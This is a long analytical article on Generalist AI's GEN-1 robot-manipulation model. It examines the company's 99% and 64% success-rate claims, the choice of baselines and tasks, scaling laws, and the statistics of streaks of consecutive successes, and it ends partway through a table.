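# GEN-1 against GEN-0: how to judge Generalist's reliability and speed figures

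## What Generalist announced in April 2026

GEN-1 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robot arms. The American start-up Generalist AI released it in April 2026, along with the company's own figures for its reliability, speed and data needs. The three headline claims were that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on average at tasks where earlier models managed 64%, that it works "roughly 3x faster than state of the art", and that it needed just one hour of robot data to reach each result. The company also posted videos of robots repeating a single task for long stretches, including one of a robot folding 200 boxes in a row. It called the success rates "production-level" but did not say what rate would qualify.

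Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded Generalist in 2024. Florence, the chief executive, had been a senior scientist at Google DeepMind. There, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he helped create RT-2 and PaLM-E, two early systems that joined language models to robots. Zeng, the chief scientist, also came from DeepMind. Barry, the chief technology officer, had worked on the four-legged robot Spot at Boston Dynamics. The company has offices in San Mateo, California, and in Somerville, just outside Boston. In June 2026 it raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Quartz (2026) reported at the time that customers were using GEN-1 but that the company had not named them.

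### How a robot foundation model learns

An ordinary factory robot repeats the same programmed movements, and engineers arrange for each part to arrive in a known place. More flexible behaviour used to take a lot of hand-written code. When Barry worked on door-opening for Spot, he and his colleagues built a separate controller for each section of the movement, as he explained in Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026). Hand-written code fails almost entirely with soft objects. In a video profile of the company, *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI*, a member of the Generalist team recalls looking at a task with flexible belts and having no idea how to write software for it.

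A robot foundation model replaces that software. It is a large neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs movements. Its developers train it in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large, varied set of recordings of physical activity, most of them unrelated to the robot's eventual job. The network learns from these how things slip, bend, catch and fall. The second, fine-tuning, continues the training on a much smaller set of data from one task, such as folding a particular box.

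Generalist takes this approach because it is betting that broad experience makes a better robot than task data alone. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, find that every leading company working on the hardest manipulation tasks has now made the same bet. They cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with models trained on a single task, in 1,800 real-world trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

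Companies differ more over where the data should come from. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records what the robot's sensors and motors do. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Generalist instead collects its pretraining data from people wearing what it calls "data hands", which Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes as wearable pincers that capture small movements and visual information. Some people wear them during their normal paid work, and others while doing laundry or whatever they like at home. Barry favors the method because it provides variety, since the devices go to thousands of places that no robot could easily visit. Generalist also argues that teleoperators work slowly because they cannot feel what the robot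 touches and they see the scene poorly and with a delay, so a model that learns from them learns slow movements.

GEN-1's pretraining data include no robot data, so the model has to learn about both the task and the robot's body from roughly one hour of robot data per task. Generalist does not say in the announcement how it gathers that data, or whether the robot's own practice attempts count towards the hour. This matters for the third headline claim because the company lists reinforcement learning (improvement through trial and error) among GEN-1's ingredients.

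Generalist uses the phrase "from scratch" in two senses. In a post on the model's design, Generalist AI (2026) states that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters are trained from scratch, meaning that the company did not start with someone else's vision-language model and add robot actions to it. In the success-rate comparisons, the from-scratch model is a version of GEN-0 trained only on the task data, with no pretraining.

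### From GEN-0 to GEN-1

Generalist released GEN-0 in November 2025. It had pretrained the model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was then adding more than 10,000 hours a week. The main finding in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* was a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of pretraining data and the model's later performance on a task. In simplified notation, the law is L(D) = (C / D)^α, where D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the next action, and C and α are constants estimated from experiments. Each doubling of the data therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining error. For an invented α of 0.1, that fraction would be about 7%.

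Prediction error doesn't directly measure whether a robot can complete a task such as folding a box, so Generalist also tested GEN-0 on real robots, in blind comparisons of models with different amounts of pretraining. Success rates rose with the amount of pretraining data. They rose further when the company fine-tuned on all the task-specific data it had, more than 550 hours, and in that setting GEN-0 already reached up to 99% "in certain cases". The new result in April 2026 was GEN-1's *average* of 99% over several tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each.

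For GEN-1, Generalist expanded the pretraining set to over half a million hours and used more computing power. Other changes included reinforcement learning, new forms of human guidance, and new techniques for running the model in real time. Generalist says GEN-1 is more accurately described as a system than a model. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data and fine-tuning steps. Because Generalist made so many changes together, the gap between the two models can't be used to measure how much the extra pretraining data helped.

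Generalist announced GEN-1 on 2 April 2026, the date in the original web address of its post. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), dated 3 April, also says the announcement came "yesterday". SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026), published on Monday 6 April, instead says the model was released on Friday, which would be 3 April.

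GEN-1 is no longer Generalist AI's newest model, but the company's case for reliability still rests on it. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, which followed in August 2026, is about how quickly a robot can learn a simple new task. After a single demonstration and no further training, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average.

### The six tasks

Generalist showed GEN-1 doing six repetitive manual jobs. Barry describes the usual set-up as "two arms at a desk".

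| Task | Run without intervention | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Kitting auto parts | More than an hour | Sorts loose car parts into a kit, which includes fitting a washer into a narrow slit |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 in a row | Folds each shirt with two arms |
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 in a row | Pulls the pads off the vacuum and flips the machine over with both hands |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 in a row | Picks up blocks and puts them in place |
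| Folding boxes | Over 200 in a row | Folds a box into its finished shape |
| Packing phones | Over 100 in a row | Puts a phone into a case |

The tasks vary in difficulty more than the list suggests. Packing a block is one short pick-and-place movement, and a robot can do 1,800 of them without meeting anything as awkward as a twisted T-shirt. In the vacuum task, the robot must judge how hard to pull on a pad, then coordinate two hands to turn a fairly bulky object. Generalist compares the phone task to its public GEN-0 demonstration at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. In that demonstration, according to Generalist AI's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo*, the parts of the box fitted together tightly and the robot had to avoid crumpling the paper and card. In a Hacker News thread about GEN-1, dgellow's *Introducing GEN-1*, one commenter on the launch video singled out the gentle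 use of a second finger to close a box and the way the robot turned a washer to fit its slot. Another found the movements so natural that he first suspected a person was controlling the arms. Generalist labels the videos "fully autonomous".

Generalist reports the run lengths imprecisely. Its text gives "over 200" boxes and "over 100" phones, while the video captions give 200 and 100. It reports how long the kitting run lasted but not how many kits were finished, and for the other five tasks it reports a count but no duration. Generalist also doesn't say in the announcement whether each run was the only attempt or the best of several, and a streak is much weaker evidence of reliability if it was the best of several.

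### Errors and interventions

Generalist describes these runs as "without intervention", which means that nobody in the room stepped in. The robot may still have made errors.

Generalist reports several ways in which GEN-1 recovers after knocking a washer so that it no longer holds it properly. It may put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into the slit so that the slit holds it while the fingers shift their grip, or bring in the other hand. In each case the robot makes an error but recovers without intervention. Barry makes the same point about human workers, who often miss a pick but nearly always finish the job, because "if they mispick, they just pick again". A run of 200 boxes could include dozens of such slips, which would slow the run but not end it.

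Failures that the robot leaves uncorrected are harder to classify. If it leaves a crooked box on the table and reaches for the next one, nobody has to step in at that moment, but somebody will have to refold the box later. A strict definition of "intervention" would include that refolding and end the streak, because it covers any human action needed to keep the robot working or correct what it did. A looser definition would include only a hand reaching into the robot's workspace. Generalist does not define the word in its announcement or publish the criteria by which it judged a box or a shirt to be a success. The box run means 200 good boxes under the strict definition, but under the looser one it means only that the robot kept going through 200 boxes, some of which may have been bad. The videos don't help much, because the company shows at least four of the six long runs at fifty times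 normal speed, and few viewers would spot a bad fold at that rate.

This distinction is easily lost in retelling. The Robot Report kept Generalist's wording, but a July press release from Elite Robots (2026), an arm manufacturer that worked with Generalist on data collection and testing, described the block and box runs as "flawless, zero-intervention performance". Nothing in the announcement it cites supports "flawless". The same sentence also mentions the arm's 100,000-hour mean time between failures and its repeatability of 0.02 millimetres, which are hardware properties with little bearing on whether a box is folded properly.

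### "Mastery" and its limits

Generalist calls what GEN-1 achieves "mastery", which it defines as a combination of reliability, speed and improvisation. Reliability means performance that holds up over many repetitions and in different settings. Speed means how quickly the robot finishes the task, not how fast its motors turn. Improvisation is the ability to find a way out of a situation that the training did not cover, and the company's main example is the washer. Generalist concedes that reliability and speed are easier to measure, and it offers only anecdotes for improvisation. The three also overlap. A robot that recovers well from its slips will succeed more often, so the success rate already partly reflects improvisation.

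Generalist also writes that improvisation can "at times" be a liability, since a robot that invents movements may invent ones its owner does not want. The company does not report how often unwanted movements occurred in the tests.

According to the announcement, some tasks would need success rates above 99%, or higher speeds, before a robot was of any use for them. As Barry put it in April, "99% is not 99.99%". Florence told Bloomberg, in remarks that Quartz reported, that GEN-1 was approaching commercial viability "for very simple tasks", typically ones that take under a minute and vary little. The company's own wording had softened by June. In April it wrote that GEN-1 "unlocks commercial viability across a broad range of applications". Generalist AI's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI* later said that GEN-1 had "demonstrated traction toward the practical thresholds required for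 real deployments", though the same post still refers to models that "cross into commercial viability".

The other limitation is that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task Generalist tried. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asked whether it did so on nearly all of them, half of them or a fifth. Generalist gives neither the number of tasks it attempted nor the results for those below 99%, so a manufacturer whose job is not among the six cannot tell from the announcement how likely GEN-1 is to reach 99% on it.

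## Recomputing the 99% and 64% averages

Generalist published success rates for only three of the six tasks in its announcement. The captions for the vacuum, box and phone videos give separate rates for GEN-1, GEN-0 and the from-scratch model. The company reports a long run for each of the other three tasks (auto parts, T-shirts and blocks) but no success rate.

| Task | From scratch | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
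|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Mean of the three | 19% | 64.3% | 99% |

The means in the last row match Generalist AI's stated averages of 19%, 64% and 99%, so the headline figures almost certainly cover only these three tasks, not all six. If they covered all six, the other three would have to average 18–20% from scratch and 63–65% with GEN-0, which would be an odd coincidence.

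Generalist doesn't say which tasks it averaged, and it gives the averages after presenting all six tasks, so readers can easily assume they cover all six. The Robot Report listed the six runs and then the averages without mentioning that half the tasks have no published rate. In his Automated interview, Barry put the gain at "66% to 99% in five months", where 66 is probably a slip for 64.

### The gain counted in failures

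Success rates close to 100% are easier to judge as failure rates, because workers have to deal with the failures. On average, GEN-0 failed about 36 times in 100 attempts and GEN-1 failed once. Failures per 100 fell from 50 to 1 on vacuums, from 38 to 1 on phones and from 19 to 1 on boxes. A site that folds 1,000 boxes would go from about 190 failures to about 10. Boxes were already GEN-0's best task, so the 64% average overstates GEN-1's improvement on them.

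The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because any rate from 98.5% up to 99.5% rounds to 99%. Average failures fell by a factor of 24 if GEN-1's rate was 98.5%, and by a factor of 71 if it was 99.5%. Generalist also writes that GEN-1 "exceeds" 99% on several tasks, so the 99% may be a minimum rather than a rounded measurement. That would explain why three such different tasks have the same score.

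### Which GEN-0 served as the baseline

In a note under the phone-packing rates, Generalist calls the comparisons "apples-to-apples" and specifies the November 2025 version of GEN-0. Generalist also says it showed a GEN-0 model "with additional advances since November 2025" on a similar task at Nvidia's GTC conference in "March 2025". The year must be a misprint, because March 2025 came before those advances. *3 robotics trends from NVIDIA GTC 2026* (Wessling, 2026) describes a phone-packing demonstration with GEN-0 at the conference in March 2026.

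With the date corrected, the note means that Generalist had a better GEN-0 a few weeks before GEN-1 came out and left it out of the comparison. Generalist says that model ran during all the open hours of the exhibition, on a type of robot the company had not worked with until shortly beforehand. Neither Generalist nor Wessling reports how many phones it packed or failed to pack. The November version is a defensible baseline, since it is the one Generalist had announced as GEN-0. But the improvement from the last GEN-0 to GEN-1 was probably smaller than the rise from 62% to 99% on phones suggests.

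"Apples-to-apples" also implies that Generalist held other conditions equal, but the company doesn't list those conditions. It says that GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each result, but says only that GEN-0 was "finetuned on these tasks". The natural reading is that both models got the same hour of data.

Reinforcement learning raises a more serious doubt. Generalist lists it among GEN-1's innovations, whereas the fine-tuning experiments in its GEN-0 announcement used supervised training, in which a model learns to copy demonstrations. If the GEN-0 baseline was also trained that way, only GEN-1 learned from practice. The company also changed its inference software, which runs the trained model on the robot in real time, and refined the robot's controls. It does not say whether GEN-0 got either improvement for the comparison, or whether the trials had a time limit, which would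 have put GEN-0, the slower model, at a disadvantage.

A company may fairly compare its whole new product with its whole old one, and a buyer may want that comparison, but no one can tell from it which changes made the difference.

### Trial counts and scoring

Generalist's text and captions include no trial counts, scoring rules or error bars for the nine rates. As of November 2026, the company's blog listed no separate technical report on GEN-1. For GEN-0, Generalist did plot real-robot success rates with standard errors.

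The percentages allow a rough estimate of the number of attempts. If 2% is a plain share of attempts, the from-scratch model must have tried the vacuum task at least 40 times, because one success in 39 already rounds to 3%. Similarly, a rounded 99% with at least one failure requires at least 67 attempts. These minimums don't hold if Generalist gave partial credit or used 99% to mean "at least 99%". With 40 attempts, GEN-0's 50% on vacuums would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. GEN-1 leads by 49 points, so its lead is unlikely to be luck even if the trials were few. It is much harder to know whether GEN-1's true rate is 97% or 99.7%, which matters more to a factory than the lead over GEN-0.

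The scoring rule can change a success rate as much as the robot's performance does. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia-led project that trained a robot with human-like hands on first-person video of people working, includes a rubric for each task. In the card-sorting task, the robot earns 0.5 for picking a single card off a tightly stacked deck, 0.9 for putting it in the correct holder with a minor disturbance, and 1.0 only for a clean placement. The paper reports complete successes separately. It also gives trial counts, so readers can check its rates in a way they can't check Generalist's. The counts reveal a mistake, since the main text has 16 trials per model for the bottle-opening task and the appendix has 12.

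People make mistakes even when they apply a clear rule. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) drew on 1,340 trials of a small robot arm picking up a ball, and an audit of the camera recordings had corrected 27 of the outcome labels, or 2%. Some corrections may only have changed one kind of failure to another, but a 2% labelling error is twice GEN-1's reported failure rate of 1%. A claim of 99% therefore needs more careful scoring than a claim of 64%. Generalist doesn't say who judged the attempts or whether anyone checked the judgements.

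### How Generalist chose its tasks

According to Barry, the company chose from the start to base its benchmarks on work that people already pay for. It reproduced partner companies' tasks in its offices, in some cases with the partners' own parts. This makes the benchmarks more relevant to a manufacturer than a task invented for a demonstration, although Barry doesn't say which of the six came from partners.

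He also says that Generalist trained models on these tasks and used the results to guide its research. Months of work on a fixed set of tasks will tend to favour the newer model on them, even if nobody intends it. Rivière and Denain warn that most robot demonstrations involve fine-tuning for a specific task in a specific setting, and that one shouldn't assume a skill transfers unless somebody has shown that it does. Barry says that Generalist's tasks move between its California and Massachusetts offices with no new data, and that a robot kept working when the team turned off the lights at a visitor's request. He gives no success rates for either case.

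A bigger problem is that Generalist may have chosen the tasks after seeing the results. It concedes that some tasks it attempted did not reach 99%. Suppose a company tries ten tasks and reaches 99% on three and 80% on the other seven. Its average over all ten is 85.7%, but if it publishes only the best three, it can truthfully report an average of 99%. *What Is Generalist Up To?*, from This Week in Robotic Learning, asks whether the company tried longer, more complex jobs and fell far short or narrowly missed. A prospective customer would learn more from those answers than from another task at 99%.

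If Generalist picked tasks because GEN-1 did well on them, that choice partly explains GEN-1's 99% average. The tasks would not have been chosen for GEN-0's scores, which average 64%, so the gap between the two models could be narrower on a task picked at random.

### What pretraining accounts for

The comparison between the from-scratch model and GEN-0 is the easier of the two to interpret, because both models have the GEN-0 design and the stated difference is pretraining. If Generalist gave both the same task data and trained both properly, the rise in the average from 19% to 64% measures what pretraining contributed at that amount of task data. The gain was 68 percentage points on boxes, 48 on vacuums and only 20 on phones, where the from-scratch model had its highest score.

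The 19% figure doesn't establish the best a robot can do without pretraining, because GEN-0 has billions of parameters and a network that large is unlikely to learn a task well from an hour of examples alone. A smaller model might do better. In Cowling's ball-picking experiments, Physical Intelligence's pretrained model π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations, while ACT, a much smaller model trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40. Picking up a ball is easier than servicing a vacuum, so the figures don't carry over, but they suggest that pretraining helps most when task data are scarce. A buyer weighing GEN-1 against a purpose-trained model would want to see results from the best purpose-trained model, not from GEN-0 without pretraining.

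The benefit of pretraining also depends on having a large enough model. In Generalist's GEN-0 experiments, models with 1 billion parameters stopped absorbing new data early on, which the company calls ossification, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

Other groups have also found large gains. Zheng and colleagues compared four versions of their model on five tasks: one with no pretraining, one trained only on a small set of closely matched human and robot recordings, one trained only on the 20,854 hours of human video, and one trained on both. The human video alone raised average task completion by more than 55% over no pretraining, and the version trained on both did best. Because they tested the two datasets separately, their results show roughly how much each contributed.

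Generalist changed the pretraining, the post-training and the software together, and did not publish how much each contributed to the increase from 64% to 99%. When it calls GEN-1 a "system", it means that components outside the trained network contributed too. To separate the effects of these changes, the company could run the old pretrained model with the new post-training and software, then the new pretrained model with the old post-training and software.

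This question matters to someone forecasting GEN-2, though a factory that buys the whole system can ignore it. Generalist expects each new generation to master harder tasks as the company scales up data and computing power. If most of the latest gain came from practice on the individual tasks, another half a million hours of recordings might not bring a comparable gain.

### Whether 99% was a new ceiling

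The 64% in the GEN-1 headline is GEN-0's average on three particular tasks, apparently with about an hour of robot data for each. It isn't the most that GEN-0 could do, because GEN-0 had already reached "up to 99% peak performance in certain cases" when Generalist AI fine-tuned it on more than 550 hours of task data, compared with 5.6 hours in the smaller setting.

This suggests that GEN-1's real advance was reaching 99% with far less task data. Generalist's stated aims support this reading. In a post on why it avoids the field's usual labels for its models, Generalist (2026) describes a plan to fix the amount of robot data allowed per task, reach a high level of performance, and then keep reducing that amount. Its milestone is to broadly achieve a success rate of at least 99% with roughly one hour of data. Generalist also claims in the GEN-1 announcement that the model sometimes matched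 GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data.

The saving is hard to quantify because Generalist does not say how many tasks shared GEN-0's 550 hours. Elsewhere in the GEN-0 announcement, it describes fine-tuning on 16 sets of tasks at once. If the 550 hours were spread evenly over those, each set would have had about 34 hours. The two amounts may also cover different kinds of data. GEN-1's one hour counts only *robot* data, so it would exclude recordings of people doing the same task with the wearable devices. Generalist doesn't say whether it used any such recordings, but it later fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on human demonstrations, so it can train that way.

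Some evidence also suggests that GEN-1 has a higher ceiling than GEN-0. "Up to" and "peak" describe GEN-0's best result, and the best of many results is usually partly luck, especially when each comes from few trials. GEN-1 averaged 99% over three tasks, which is harder to do by chance. Generalist also wrote in April that GEN-0 had not performed well enough for commercial use, which would be strange if it had regularly reached 99%.

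On balance, the evidence favors the data-efficiency reading. To show that GEN-1 has a higher reliability ceiling, Generalist would have to give both models plenty of data on the same tasks and run enough attempts to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. It has not published such a test. A smaller data requirement may be more useful to a manufacturer than a higher ceiling, because it lowers the cost of setting up each new job, but it does not show whether the robot will fail less often than once in a hundred attempts.

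### Why prediction error is not a failure rate

Generalist's argument that more data will keep improving its robots rests on GEN-0's scaling law, L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where D_c and α are fitted constants. D is the amount of pretraining data, measured in recorded action sequences, and the amount of task data stays fixed as D varies.

Taking logarithms gives log L = α log D_c − α log D, which is a downward-sloping straight line on logarithmic axes, with steepness α. If α is again 0.1, an invented value, halving the error would take 2^10 times as much data, or 1,024 times. Increasing the data from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would lower the error by about 6%.

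The law covers only prediction error, so a small improvement of 6% doesn't rule out a drop from 36 failures in 100 to one. Prediction error is an average over every moment of a recording. A hand that strays a few millimetres adds to that error even when it is crossing an empty table and does no harm, but straying that far at the mouth of a narrow slit can ruin the attempt.

A robot's success rate can be sensitive to small changes in how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 moments at which a mistake would make the robot fail, and the robot gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p^20, so a 64% success rate corresponds to a 2.2% chance of a mistake at each moment, and a 99% success rate to about 0.05%. Real tasks are more complicated, partly because a robot that can recover from its mistakes will succeed more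 often than this formula implies. A model could therefore become much more reliable with almost no change in its average prediction error, if it improved at these moments or learned to recover from mistakes.

In prediction tests, the model also never faces the results of its own mistakes, because each step starts from a situation that a competent demonstrator created. On a real robot, the model's own actions create the situations, so a small early mistake can lead to one that no demonstration covers, where the model makes a larger mistake. Some failures also never occur in demonstrations.

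Cowling compared four kinds of model in 930 of the ball-picking trials. One version of the Diffusion Policy model had the lowest error on unseen demonstrations, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of those trials, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the operator moved, so holding still was often the correct prediction at the start. When Cowling cut those pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70, although the prediction scores got slightly worse.

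Some evidence does link lower prediction error to better performance on real robots. Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on five amounts of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. As the data grew, prediction error fell steadily and average task completion on the real robot rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Their law, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), differs from Generalist's in that each doubling of the data subtracts a fixed amount from the error instead of a fixed fraction. (They define D in hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, so they probably mean thousands of hours.) *UniWAM* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with error falling and real-robot success rising as pretraining data grew to 5,000 hours.

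These results conflict less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues changed the amount of data and kept the model and method the same. Cowling also found that error fell and success rose as he gave one kind of model more demonstrations. The link failed when he compared different kinds of model, or copies of one model trained on the same demonstrations. His study covers one task on one cheap arm, under dimmer light than in the recordings, so it can't show whether the same is true of a model of GEN-1's size. Still, GEN-0 and GEN-1 differ in method as well as data, and prediction error was least informative in that situation.

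In its GEN-0 experiments, Generalist tracked both prediction error and reverse KL divergence, a statistic that penalises a model for producing actions unlike those in the demonstrations. Models with low values on both tended to do better after supervised fine-tuning. But the company notes that a model with high prediction error and low reverse KL can be helpful for reinforcement learning, because it keeps a wider range of possible actions. The model with the lowest prediction error may therefore not be the best starting point for a system that learns by practice, as GEN-1 does.

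### GEN-1.5's 59% and 83%

In August 2026 Generalist AI reported two average success rates for GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening zippers and jars and taking money out of a wallet. The model averaged 59% after seeing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, which stayed in its short-term memory while it worked, like an example in a chatbot prompt. It averaged 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, for each task. The company gives standard deviations of 10 and 9 percentage points but does not say whether they describe the spread between tasks or between repeated tests.

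These numbers are lower than GEN-1's 99%, but they measure performance after much less training on each task. GEN-1 had about an hour of robot data for each task, at least 300 times the length of the single demonstration and 12 times the five minutes, as well as post-training aimed at that task. Generalist says that adapting earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of training steps, while GEN-1.5 took ten, which changed its weights by less than 0.15%. The company presents the one-demonstration result as a quick route to basic competence, which further training could then refine.

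The scores can't show that GEN-1.5 is better than GEN-1 either. GEN-1.5's ten tasks are simple, and 83% on jars and zippers may be easier to reach than GEN-0's 64% on vacuums, boxes and phones. Generalist has not published GEN-1.5's scores on those last three tasks after a full hour of data, which would show whether its failure rate has fallen below 1%.

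## Working out what 200 box folds in a row prove

Unlike Generalist's percentages, the run of 200 boxes comes with a number of attempts. Readers can use that number to calculate which success rates fit the run, assuming that each attempt was independent and that nobody picked the run out of a longer record. Generalist doesn't say whether either assumption holds.

### The chance of a long streak

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability p on every attempt, regardless of earlier results. It succeeds twice in a row with probability p × p, and n times in a row with probability p^n. This probability falls quickly as n grows, even when p is high. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation framework for factory tasks from the company Holiday Robotics, gives the example of a robot doing 20 consecutive jobs. With a 95% success rate, the robot completes them all only 36% of the time, and with a 99%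 rate, 82% of the time.

A robot with a true rate of 99% has a 13% chance of a clean run over 200 boxes. For an even chance, it would need a true rate of about 99.65%. At GEN-0's 81%, the chance is about 5 in 10^19. The run is therefore very strong evidence that GEN-1 needs help with boxes less often than GEN-0 failed at them, but much weaker evidence on whether GEN-1's rate is 98.5%, 99% or 99.9%.

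### The lowest rate that fits the run

The 95% lower confidence bound is the success rate p at which a streak of n successes would have only a 5% chance. Setting p^n = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n), which is 98.5% for 200 successes. At any lower rate, the chance of 200 successes in a row would be less than 5%.

For long runs, the bound is roughly 1 − 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 200 boxes, 3/200 is 1.5%, so the bound is again 98.5%.

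The 200 boxes therefore don't establish a 99% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) describes the general method for equipment that detects contraband, and it applies to anything that either passes or fails. A perfect run of n supports a success rate of at least p with confidence 1 − p^n, so 200 boxes support 99% with 87% confidence. For 95% confidence, the robot needs log(0.05)/log(0.99) successes in a row, which rounds up to 299. The required number rises steeply as the target rate approaches 100%.

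"95% confidence" means that if many testers each calculated a bound this way, no more than one in 20 would get a bound above their robot's true rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that GEN-1's rate is above 98.5%.

Published bounds also differ because some allow for error in one direction and others in both. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives a one-sided upper limit of about 14% on the failure rate. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) gives a two-sided lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which means a failure rate of up to nearly 17%. Both are correct, but the two-sided method splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends. For 200 boxes folded in a row, it would give a lower limit of 98.2% on the success rate. One-sided bounds suit a reader who only wants to know how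 high the failure rate might be.

The same formula applies to Generalist's other runs, using the counts in the company's text and captions.

| Run | Successes in a row | Lower bound on the rate | Interventions per 1,000 attempts that the run still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% | 34 |
| Packing phones | 100 | 97.0% | 30 |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 98.5% | 15 |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 98.5% | 15 |
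| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 99.8% | 2 |

Only the block run is long enough to show a rate above 99%, and it is the easiest of the tasks. A robot that needed help with one block in a hundred would get through 1,800 without help about once in 72 million tries. The shirt run could have come from a robot that needed help with one shirt in 29. For shirts and blocks, these bounds are the only reliability figures a reader can get. The auto-parts run gives no bound because it has no count.

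All five bounds concern interventions, so under the looser meaning of that word the share of good boxes could be lower than 98.5%.

### What a 99% success rate proves

If a robot succeeds 99 times in 100, the standard exact interval for its true success rate is the Clopper-Pearson interval. The lower end is the rate at which 99 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 99 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from 94.6% to 99.97%, so the true failure rate could be anything from about one in 18 to about one in 4,000.

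Many papers use a simpler formula that adds and subtracts the same margin from the observed success rate. For 99 successes in 100 trials, it gives 97.0% to 101%, so the upper limit is impossible and the lower limit is too high. The exact interval avoids both problems. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), it contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, for any number of trials and any true rate, provided the trials are independent and all have the same chance of success.

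Robot researchers rarely run enough trials for such distinctions. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) put the usual number at 20 to 30 trials per model. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, recommends about 100 trials to estimate a single success rate, because that keeps the margin of error within ten percentage points. The margin is widest for a robot that succeeds half the time. Near 99% the interval is narrower, but most of it lies below the measured rate.

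A single failure also lowers the bound a lot. The one-sided lower bound is 97.0% for 100 successes in 100 attempts and 95.3% for 99 in 100. For 198 in 200, it is still only 96.9%. So a run of 200 successes without a failure is better evidence of reliability than a measured rate of 99% over the same number of attempts, as long as the run was not specially chosen. If Generalist's 99% came from the minimum of 67 attempts, with one failure, the two-sided interval would start at 92%.

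### Whether the rates and the streaks fit together

For vacuums, boxes and phones, Generalist published both a success rate and a streak of consecutive successes. If the true success rate were exactly 99%, the robot would complete 200 vacuums in a row 13% of the time, 200 boxes also 13% of the time, and 100 phones 37% of the time. It would complete all three streaks on the first try only 0.7% of the time, because 0.99^500 is 0.0066. Either Generalist was very lucky or at least one assumption in this calculation is wrong, such as the rate being exactly 99% or each streak being a first try.

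The true rates may be higher than 99%. At 99.5%, the highest rate that could still round down to 99%, the chance of all three streaks rises to 8%, so rounding removes most but not all of the conflict. At 99.9%, the chance is 61%. When Generalist AI introduced GEN-1.5, it credited GEN-1 with "99%+ success rates", which allows for rates above 99%. A company with a rate of 99.9% would normally want to publish it, but Generalist AI might not have run the thousands of attempts needed to show it.

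The success rates and the streaks may also come from different tests. If the 200 boxes were among the attempts behind the 99%, and that figure is an ordinary rounded percentage, the other attempts must have included at least two failures, since 200 successes in 201 attempts would round to 100%. A company might deliberately start the robot from awkward positions when measuring its success rate, then give it a tidy stack for the long run. Both figures would be accurate, but only the lower one would reflect how the robot handles an untidy stack.

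Or the success rate and the run of 200 may measure different things. If a crooked box lowers the success rate but doesn't end a run "without intervention", a robot could fold two of 200 boxes crookedly, score 99%, and still complete the run.

The remaining explanation is that Generalist tried more than once. If it made five separate attempts at each of the three runs and published the best, a robot with a true success rate of 99% would produce all three streaks 24% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a single attempt at each. This would take little effort and no dishonesty, since anyone filming a demonstration will start again if the third box goes wrong. The published figures fit a robot at 99.8% filmed once about as well as a robot at 99% filmed several times, and the announcement doesn't include enough information to tell which is true.

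### How long it takes to find a streak of 200

A company that tests a robot every day for months can search its records for the longest stretch without an intervention, which is a stronger form of selection than making a few fresh starts. With enough attempts, any robot that sometimes succeeds will produce a streak of 200.

Let E_n be the average number of attempts the robot needs to complete n folds in a row. It must first complete n − 1 in a row, which takes E_(n−1) attempts on average, and then make one more attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the count restarts from zero, so E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + (1 − p)E_n. Since E_0 = 0, this gives E_n = (p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p).

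| True success rate | Chance of 200 in a row at the first try | Average attempts until a streak of 200 |
|---|---|---|
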